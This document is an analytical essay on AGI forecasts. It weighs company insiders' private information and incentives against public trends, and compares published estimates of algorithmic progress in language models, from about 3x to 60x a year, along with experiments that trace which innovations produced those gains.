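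However, a computer program can check a proof step by step, as VentureBeat describes for this one, whereas testing whether a training method works at a larger scale takes an expensive experiment. Context and know-how may also be slow to acquire. Agents' success rates inside OpenAI vary widely, even among research tasks. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

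Personal experience of working with AI can support a shorter or a longer forecast. Karpathy's estimate partly reflected his difficulty in getting agents to help with an unusual program, and it predates the coding agents of 2026. OpenAI's researchers have used those newer agents, but their experience varies by team. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models. Pretraining specialists had developed some solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

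Pachocki's warning about 2027 relies on results from an unreleased model and an analogy between mathematics and deep-learning research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After an upgrade, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. He suggests that deep-learning research could see a similar run of results, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. Outsiders can judge the analogy, but at the time they couldn't see the thread or test the model.

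Insiders also know how much compute their company plans to use and when. In La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei announces that Anthropic has moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. He published this on 30 November, so until then an outsider estimating when the next model would arrive might have assumed that training was under way. Unpublished methods may matter more than schedules, but insiders seldom say enough about them for outsiders to estimate their effect.

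### How much an early look is worth

Researchers at OpenAI could have seen their models' pretraining loss start to fall faster months before anyone outside the company could measure it. Pachocki published the models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than between 2022 and 2025.

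Even so, knowing about a new method a few months early justifies only a small difference in forecast dates. In the worked example earlier, a one-off tenfold gain in efficiency brought a milestone forward by 0.85 years. Someone who knew about such a gain would give an earlier date than someone who didn't, but the difference should mostly disappear once a model with that gain was released and others could test it. Early knowledge can't explain why company leaders' forecasts differ from the LEAP panel's by two decades.

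Evidence that progress has sped up permanently would justify a bigger revision. But if a milestone is thirty years away at the old pace, reaching it in two years would require progress to average fifteen times that pace. Most of the disagreement must come from different views on what counts as AGI, how much effective compute it requires and whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. Access to a company's models helps mainly with the last question.

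Insiders also have a limited view of the field. An Anthropic researcher, for example, has no access to Google DeepMind's unpublished methods. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, that limits how much one company's secrets can change when any company first reaches a milestone.

### Selection, incentives and loose definitions

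People who think AGI is close have more reason to join and stay at a company that is trying to build it. Employees' forecasts would then be earlier than outsiders' even if nobody exaggerated. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, perhaps for a similar reason.

Company leaders also read and respond to each other. Wang said that leaders of other labs had already made many of the same points he was making. Agreement among executives is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently. By October 2026, Hassabis and Amodei were giving dates within about a year of each other, although Hassabis had been far more cautious in December. Both may have responded to the same technical progress, or to a change of opinion within the industry.

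Fundraising gives companies a reason to prefer early dates, since investors may pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Seeking regulation could give them another. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's report that leading labs would be able to shape rules aimed at them and keep competitors out, and early dates make such rules easier to justify. Hassabis told Axios that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

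Loose definitions make early dates harder to refute. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A critic using a stricter standard could say that OpenAI had missed its goal.

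### Testing both explanations

If insiders have useful private information, their claims should predict later public results better than public trends do. Amodei's recent claim that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026 can be tested this way, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Riemann proof came two months after his essay, and OpenAI's loss data confirmed a sharp acceleration at another company. But that acceleration began in February, and models were already producing new mathematics when Amodei wrote, so an outsider following public results might have expected more.

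The difference between what companies and outsiders see is smaller on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, and an average over more than a year could hide a jump in the last few months, but these figures don't suggest that progress inside OpenAI has been completely different from what outsiders see.

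If incentives explain early forecasts, people with a financial or political interest in early dates should give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people without one. Karpathy's and LeCun's views fit this prediction, although LeCun's company also benefits if investors doubt language models. Paul Christiano's views are harder to explain this way. He left OpenAI in 2021 and now leads an alignment research group and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. Speaking only for himself, he also argues that the industry should probably slow down now, which would not obviously help OpenAI raise money.

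Legg's forecast is also hard to attribute to today's incentives, since he made it long before AI companies were raising billions of dollars. Hassabis gives an early date while arguing that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", so a wish for strict rules can't easily explain his forecast. These examples weaken the claim that insiders simply say what benefits their employers, but they don't rule out that insiders' sincere beliefs are affected by who chooses to work at AI companies or by what their colleagues think.

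Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are limited as evidence in the same way. Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its loss data, which METR confirmed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Such decisions suggest that company leaders believe their warnings. But people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief, and announcing a delay publicly may also improve a company's reputation.

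If a person's incentives stay constant, changes in their forecasts should be more informative than the dates themselves, as with the surveys. Hassabis's revision would then be stronger evidence than his 2028 date. But incentives also changed in 2026, when several company leaders began campaigning for common safety limits. Insiders' predictions whose dates have already passed provide a more direct test, and the section on past forecasts covers them.

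### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

Suppose an executive says that an unpublished method has brought AGI two years closer. At the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year, two years of progress is a 225-fold increase in effective compute. To match that, a one-off improvement would need a compute-equivalent gain more than twenty times Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models. A smaller gain would be enough if the method also sped up later progress. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how much compute the method saves, at what scales the company tested it, and whether the savings grow with scale. They would also need to know whether competitors already use it, because part of the gain would then already be in the public trend.

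OpenAI published loss data of a kind that leading labs normally treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but what the data means is disputed. It shows that the models improved at predicting this sample of code. The cause remains uncertain, because loss can fall through more compute, better methods or better data.

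Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that it happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

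If gw is right, progress may slow towards its earlier rate once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. If AI is now finding new improvements faster than people did, the current pace may continue or increase. The difference affects how soon new capabilities arrive. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate since February, about 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about two years and nine months.

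In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI assistance with research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't instead be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than at OpenAI. The public scores alone can't settle the question, though Anthropic's training records could help.

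In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on everyday work to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks than prominent forecasts imply. He uses little, if any, data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released comparable detail. Outsiders therefore have less evidence for testing the claims of Anthropic, whose leaders give some of the earliest dates for transformative AI.

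Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them check the company's claims without the company publishing its methods. Everyone else would still have to trust the evaluators' summary. METR has already assessed whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic let it share almost none of the relevant data.

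## How fast algorithms have improved, estimated from published models

Outsiders without access to a company's training records can estimate algorithmic progress from public information: a model's release date, its test scores and often an estimate of its training compute. If newer models reach the same scores with less compute, methods have probably improved. Estimates made this way range from about 3x to 60x a year, but they rely on thin data and don't all measure the same thing.

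Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually estimate how much AI should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to algorithms. The estimate therefore also includes the effect of anything else that raises scores, such as better training data. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain.

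### About 3x a year, from 2012 to 2023

The first estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that researchers could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) analysed more than a hundred image-recognition models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

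Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models in 2024. From about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models, they collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. They could use 231 of them, because they needed each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and perplexity (the loss expressed on a different scale, where lower is better). They then added time to the scaling law introduced earlier:

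L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the rates at which better methods shrink the two errors for a fixed number of parameters N and amount of data D. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others.

To combine p and q into a single figure, they calculated how long better methods take to match the effect of doubling training compute. Suppose one year of progress reduces the data error as much as doubling the dataset would, and two years reduce the size error as much as doubling the parameters would. After two years, effective data has quadrupled and effective model size has doubled. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so effective compute has grown eightfold, doubling every eight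 months.

Those inputs are invented, but the result is close to the actual estimate. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. If we round this to eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

The uncertainty is larger than many citations of the study suggest. Epoch AI's post about it gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The abstract of Ho and colleagues' NeurIPS paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one, but Ho and colleagues updated their data between the post and the paper.

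The formula also assumes a steady rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, only a break in 2017 made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They had too little data to rule out smaller changes, so they couldn't tell whether progress came in cycles.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues divided progress between compute and algorithms in two ways, the first of which compares growth rates. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplied together, these gains made effective compute 22 billion times larger. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the increase.

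The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000x between any two models in their data, and the innovations tested by removing them one at a time account for less than 10x at small scales, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Adding the paper's estimate for innovations it didn't test, taken from other research, still gives less than 100x. The total also depends heavily on the dates used. Halving the required compute every 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 7,400x over nine years and 20,000x over ten.

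The second way measures how much each factor lowered the error between one particular model and another. The contributions interact, so the credit for a better algorithm depends on whether it is added before or after the extra compute. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. This attributes 60–95% of the gains to more compute and data and 5–40% to algorithms.

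Algorithms account for a shrinking share of the improvement in language models. They contributed about a third of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer, but only about 7% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear decline in the rate of algorithmic progress after 2018, and think the share most likely fell because spending on compute grew faster.

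The study's weakest assumption is that everyone training a model at a given time had equally good methods. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, calls this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay. The estimate is too low if the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, because the formula then attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. If developers with little compute made up for it with better methods, the estimate is too high. Ho reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

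### About 6x a year on a combined benchmark scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test, and it hardly registers what reasoning training adds. Benchmarks cover more abilities, but most become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models rarely have informative scores on the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

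score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. To find how much of such a gain comes from algorithms, the Rosetta Stone paper relates capability to training compute F:

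C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models from one family, trained with the same recipe at different sizes, share the same b, so comparing them gives k. Three families had enough data for this: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k is 0.168. Using this value, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to grow by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, each year to achieve the same improvement.

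If compute stayed constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so slightly more than half of that progress would come from algorithms. At 0.3 units a year, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken about three and a half years.

The weak point of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models. Because k divides the exponent, small differences in k have large effects. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives algorithmic progress of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1's 0.12 gives 20x. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also didn't have enough data to test for scale-dependent innovations, so they ruled them out by assuming that k never changes.

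### 16x to 60x a year for catching up

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and uses a simpler method. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it identifies the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. It then fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

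The median of the lines is 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights MIRI chose by judgement, is 57x, which MIRI rounds to 60x. The average depends heavily on one level, 45 points, where the requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that level out lowers the average to about 25x but barely changes the median, so 16x is the safer figure.

That extreme result illustrates the method's weakest assumption, that the first model to reach a level shows how much compute the best methods then required. xAI's Grok 3, which had a very large training run, was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with about a tenth of the estimated compute. MIRI acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in a week. OpenAI's o1 might have been an earlier starting point that used less compute, but the dataset has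 no good estimate of its training compute.

Another problem is that the method always selects the model with the lowest compute, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. The analysis initially gave 200x a year, before MIRI corrected a few such errors. MIRI's overall estimate, which also considers other studies, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series supports a high estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released about 7.5 months earlier, and scored better. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40x a year. But MIRI picked this pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency, so the comparison can't show how typical such savings are.

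Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that results spread this widely show the method is unreliable. He first attributed the high figure to Grok 3 and one LLaMA model, but withdrew that explanation after MIRI removed both and still got 44x for the average and 16x for the median. He also agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. The two sides disagreed much more about the method than about what would happen. Both predicted how much compute would be needed by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier, and MIRI's central forecast implied a 20-fold saving while Shah's implied about 13-fold.

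### Why the estimates differ

If better methods saved the same share of compute at every scale, catch-up progress towards old capabilities and frontier progress towards new ones would happen at the same rate. The 2024 study includes this assumption in its formula, which is why people use its 3x estimate for both kinds of progress.

The Rosetta Stone data suggest that the two rates differ. Methods improved by 6x a year among the most capable models at each date, and by 9x a year among the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they were the most capable. When the paper tracked fixed capability levels, as MIRI did, the median was around 10x a year, with results from 2x to 400x. Much of the gap between 6x and 16x therefore comes from the choice of what to track, apart from any differences in benchmarks or models.

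Distillation is an obvious reason for catch-up to be faster, since it requires a larger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT using 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

The effect is hard to find in the data, though. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes models known to be distilled, and including them lowers its estimate slightly, from 6x to 5x. This may be because companies seldom disclose distillation, so the original sample probably already contained some distilled models. MIRI deliberately includes distilled models in its measure of catching up, reasoning that future developers will also be able to learn from existing models.

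The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues' 3x is for pretraining alone, while benchmark scores include some of the benefit of later stages. Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they use much more compute when they answer. MIRI takes each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counts only training compute, mostly from pretraining. Part of the apparent saving is therefore compute that is now spent running the model instead of training it. MIRI thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, since the cost of a single task is usually small. Shah thinks it matters for tasks that are only now becoming economically useful.

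Better data could explain a large share of all these figures. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers now train on data aimed at the skills people test. He suspects that Llama 2 (2023) would still do better than the newer Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and varieties of internet spam, but nobody measures this. On a test of everything in their training data, recent models would look less efficient than they do on benchmarks.

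Some of this is real progress, because skill at mathematics is more useful than knowledge of spam. But if the training data closely resemble the test questions, scores rise without an equal gain on other tasks. The index MIRI used adds to the problem by including recent tests of agents, a kind of task hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Old models look worse on these tests than on tests from their own time, so the later improvement looks larger. Epoch AI's Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

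Algorithms may have contributed less to progress at the frontier than even the 6x figure implies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5x while frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about a fifth of the combined growth, compared with more than half in the Rosetta Stone paper. Part of the gap may come from methods that only one company has, which Mertens and his colleagues count separately. These methods changed the compute that developers needed for the same capability by up to 61x. The researchers conclude that such methods do more to fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models than to keep a company ahead at the frontier.

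### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5x to 10x a year.

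Several things besides better algorithms lower prices, including cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. Prices for these models fell about 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dividing by a 1.43x annual improvement in hardware leaves 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. A mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result.

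The estimate depends heavily on selecting only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted figure for the science questions was 0.85x, so the cost of a given score rose slightly. They suggest that other developers were aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test. The rate also varies with the score, from 1.7x a year for the lowest scores to 31x for the highest, before any adjustment for hardware or competition.

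The price result is close to the older training estimate, but their agreement is weak evidence for either, because the training estimate describes pretraining between 2012 and 2023 and the price result describes the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the two as yearly rates, which work out at 2.7x for training and 3.2x for prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, adds Amodei's guess of about 4x and notes how closely the three figures agree.

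Training and running costs can move in opposite directions without a new algorithm. In MIRI's Qwen comparison, the newer model took a tenth of the training compute but cost more to run on the tests, because it generated many more tokens. A developer can also do the reverse by training a small model for longer than necessary to make it cheaper to run.

Falling prices for old capabilities are also weak evidence about new ones. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. On the science questions, about half of the progress among best-value models disappears when cost is held constant. Controlling for cost makes no difference for the seven models that set new records, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

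### How the choice of rate moves a date

Forecasters make this choice even when they don't discuss it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at about 4x a year and cites an estimate of 6x for algorithms, which together would give 24x. It then uses a deliberately cautious 10x for effective compute, equivalent to algorithms improving by only 2.5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5x for compute and 2x to 6x for algorithms. At those rates, the earlier example of a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be 2.0 to 3.0 years away.

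The table below compares three of the estimates. The first two columns of dates use the same 1,000-fold milestone, with compute growing 5x or 1.5x a year. The last column uses a milestone that would arrive in three years if compute kept growing 5x a year, but assumes that growth drops to 1.5x immediately.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to 1,000x, compute at 5x | Years to 1,000x, compute at 1.5x | Years to a milestone three years away, if compute slows |
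|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.55 | 4.59 | 5.40 |
| 6x | 2.03 | 3.14 | 4.64 |
| 16x | 1.58 | 2.17 | 4.14 |

Using 16x instead of 3x for algorithmic progress brings the 1,000-fold milestone forward by about a year at current compute growth, and by 2.4 years if compute growth slows. It brings the millionfold milestone forward by 1.9 and 4.8 years, respectively.

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows how much effective compute the milestone requires. Many forecasters instead use past progress to estimate how far away it is, and then the rate of algorithmic progress matters less. If algorithms have been improving by 16x a year instead of 3x, past gains in capability took more effective compute than people thought, and future gains will too. A milestone three years away at the current pace would need about 3,400 times more effective compute at the 3x rate and 512,000 times more at the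 16x rate, but it would arrive in three years either way. The rate changes the date only if compute growth changes, and even then 16x saves 1.3 years instead of 2.4. A forecaster who raises the rate but keeps the old compute requirement will therefore predict too early a date.

For forecasting dates at the frontier, 6x is the most suitable published figure, because it comes from the most capable models and includes some of the benefit of reasoning training. Forecasters who use it should also give its range, 1x to 50x. The 3x figure is suitable for pretraining, but forecasters who use it must add the gains from later stages of training separately. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, but this may be too high for the frontier because he based it partly on catch-up estimates.

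MIRI's 16x and 60x figures are relevant to a different question, how soon other developers will be able to afford to reproduce an existing capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3x to 60x in this way to argue that governments would have to keep lowering any legal limit on training compute. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, it would take about 10²⁴ in two years at 3x a year and 4 × 10²² at 16x. Regulators would find the smaller training run harder to detect.

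Even the 6x figure may not last if compute growth slows, because some methods help only at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until developers have enough compute to use them. It also raises the more hopeful possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

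All of these estimates rely on models released by the end of 2025, so they can't reflect whatever caused OpenAI's pretraining loss to start falling faster in February 2026. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject includes no newer estimate of the rate.

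## Experiments on which innovations produce the gains

Researchers can measure how much a method contributes by training a model with and without it and comparing how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Estimates from published models don't show which methods produced the gains. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to trace the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Most of the tested methods gave small gains. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data appear to account for most of the total, because their advantages grow with compute.

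### Replacing one component at a time

The team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older version. They retuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 200 possible next tokens, so these models were very weak. The team chose it because it was the lowest loss that every version of the model reached.

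| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them afterwards (post-RMSNorm) | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each block | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
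| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components at once, the separate results predicted a 3.55x loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33x, or 2.7x when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a new design than in its original one.

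Altogether, the modern transformer was 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Other researchers' results suggest further gains of about 3x from better datasets, 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplying all four gains gives 76x, still about 290 times too small to explain Ho and colleagues' figure.

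### Why some gains grow with compute

A method's gain at small scale would understate its later value if loss falls faster with compute under the new method than under the old one. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove follows these curves, where C is compute and the other letters on the right are constants:

old method: L − E = a × C^(−α)

new method: L − E = b × C^(−β)

To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute the old method needs. It comes to (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α), where C is now the compute used with the new method. Dividing by C gives

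compute-equivalent gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute for as long as both curves hold. Even when β/α is only 1.1, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.1, or about two.

Gundlach's team estimated these exponents by training LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer resembling the 2017 original and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the value of the refinements made since 2017 stays roughly constant as compute grows. AdamW and SGD also had similar exponents. But the original transformer's exponent is 1.33 times the LSTM's, so its advantage over the LSTM grows about tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute.

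*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the growth using an earlier version of the paper. It gives the transformer's gain over the LSTM as about 6x at 10¹⁵ operations, 28x at 10¹⁷ and 91x at the scale of the original transformer.

The other large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data as only C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at similar rates, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Under the older rule, models become increasingly too large for their data as compute grows, so the gain from the correction also grows. Gundlach's team calculated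 this gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law instead of training new models, and got 1.2x at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46x at 10²⁵.

The team used 1.3 × 10²² operations to represent training budgets in 2023. Their total at that scale breaks down as follows, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the 2020 rule for model size | 352x | 72% |
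| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Innovations with constant gains | 2.6x | 12% |
| All sources | about 3,360x | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the experiments and calculations account for about 81% of the 22,000x estimate.

### How reliable the breakdown is

Almost all of the total depends on extrapolation. Training the team's largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so their 2023 figure assumes that the fitted curves hold across a further increase of about 65,000-fold in compute. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the fit anchored to results at 10¹⁶ operations. The 2026 ICML abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930x, about twice the figure in the later revision.

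The LSTM's scaling exponent is particularly uncertain. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found little work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might improve faster with compute, and the transformer would then account for less of the gains.

The experiments help explain why estimates of the transformer's gain differ. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2x (95% confidence interval 3.3x to 45.7x) by comparing transformers with other designs across their whole dataset, which combines models of very different sizes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculated 20x to 50x from the translation results in the original transformer paper. If the gain does grow with compute, all these figures could be roughly right at some scale, but none would hold at every scale.

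Mixture-of-experts models could explain much of the remaining factor of 6.5. Gundlach's team assumed that these models give a constant gain of at most 2x, but Forethought cites one study that estimates 7x at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size conflict. Using 7x instead of 2x would close most of the gap.

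Better data is another possible explanation, but the team ran no experiments on it. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with datasets from different years. GPT-2's dataset was about nine billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. Newer datasets cover far more of the web, and for some of them a trained classifier selected text likely to improve a model. The results seem to imply that better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, though Patel and Han call this a naive interpretation. Their comparison also leaves out the switch to transformers, which matters most in Gundlach's breakdown, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

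*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 produced perhaps another 10x on top of the gain from the transformer. It relies heavily on Gundlach's experiments, so it adds little independent support for them.

### What this changes in a forecast

Efficiency measured against an old method can keep rising even if developers have stopped finding improvements on current methods. Gundlach's team imagined developers training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, without inventing anything after the first year. Its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer, because the team assumed that mixture-of-experts gains don't grow with compute.

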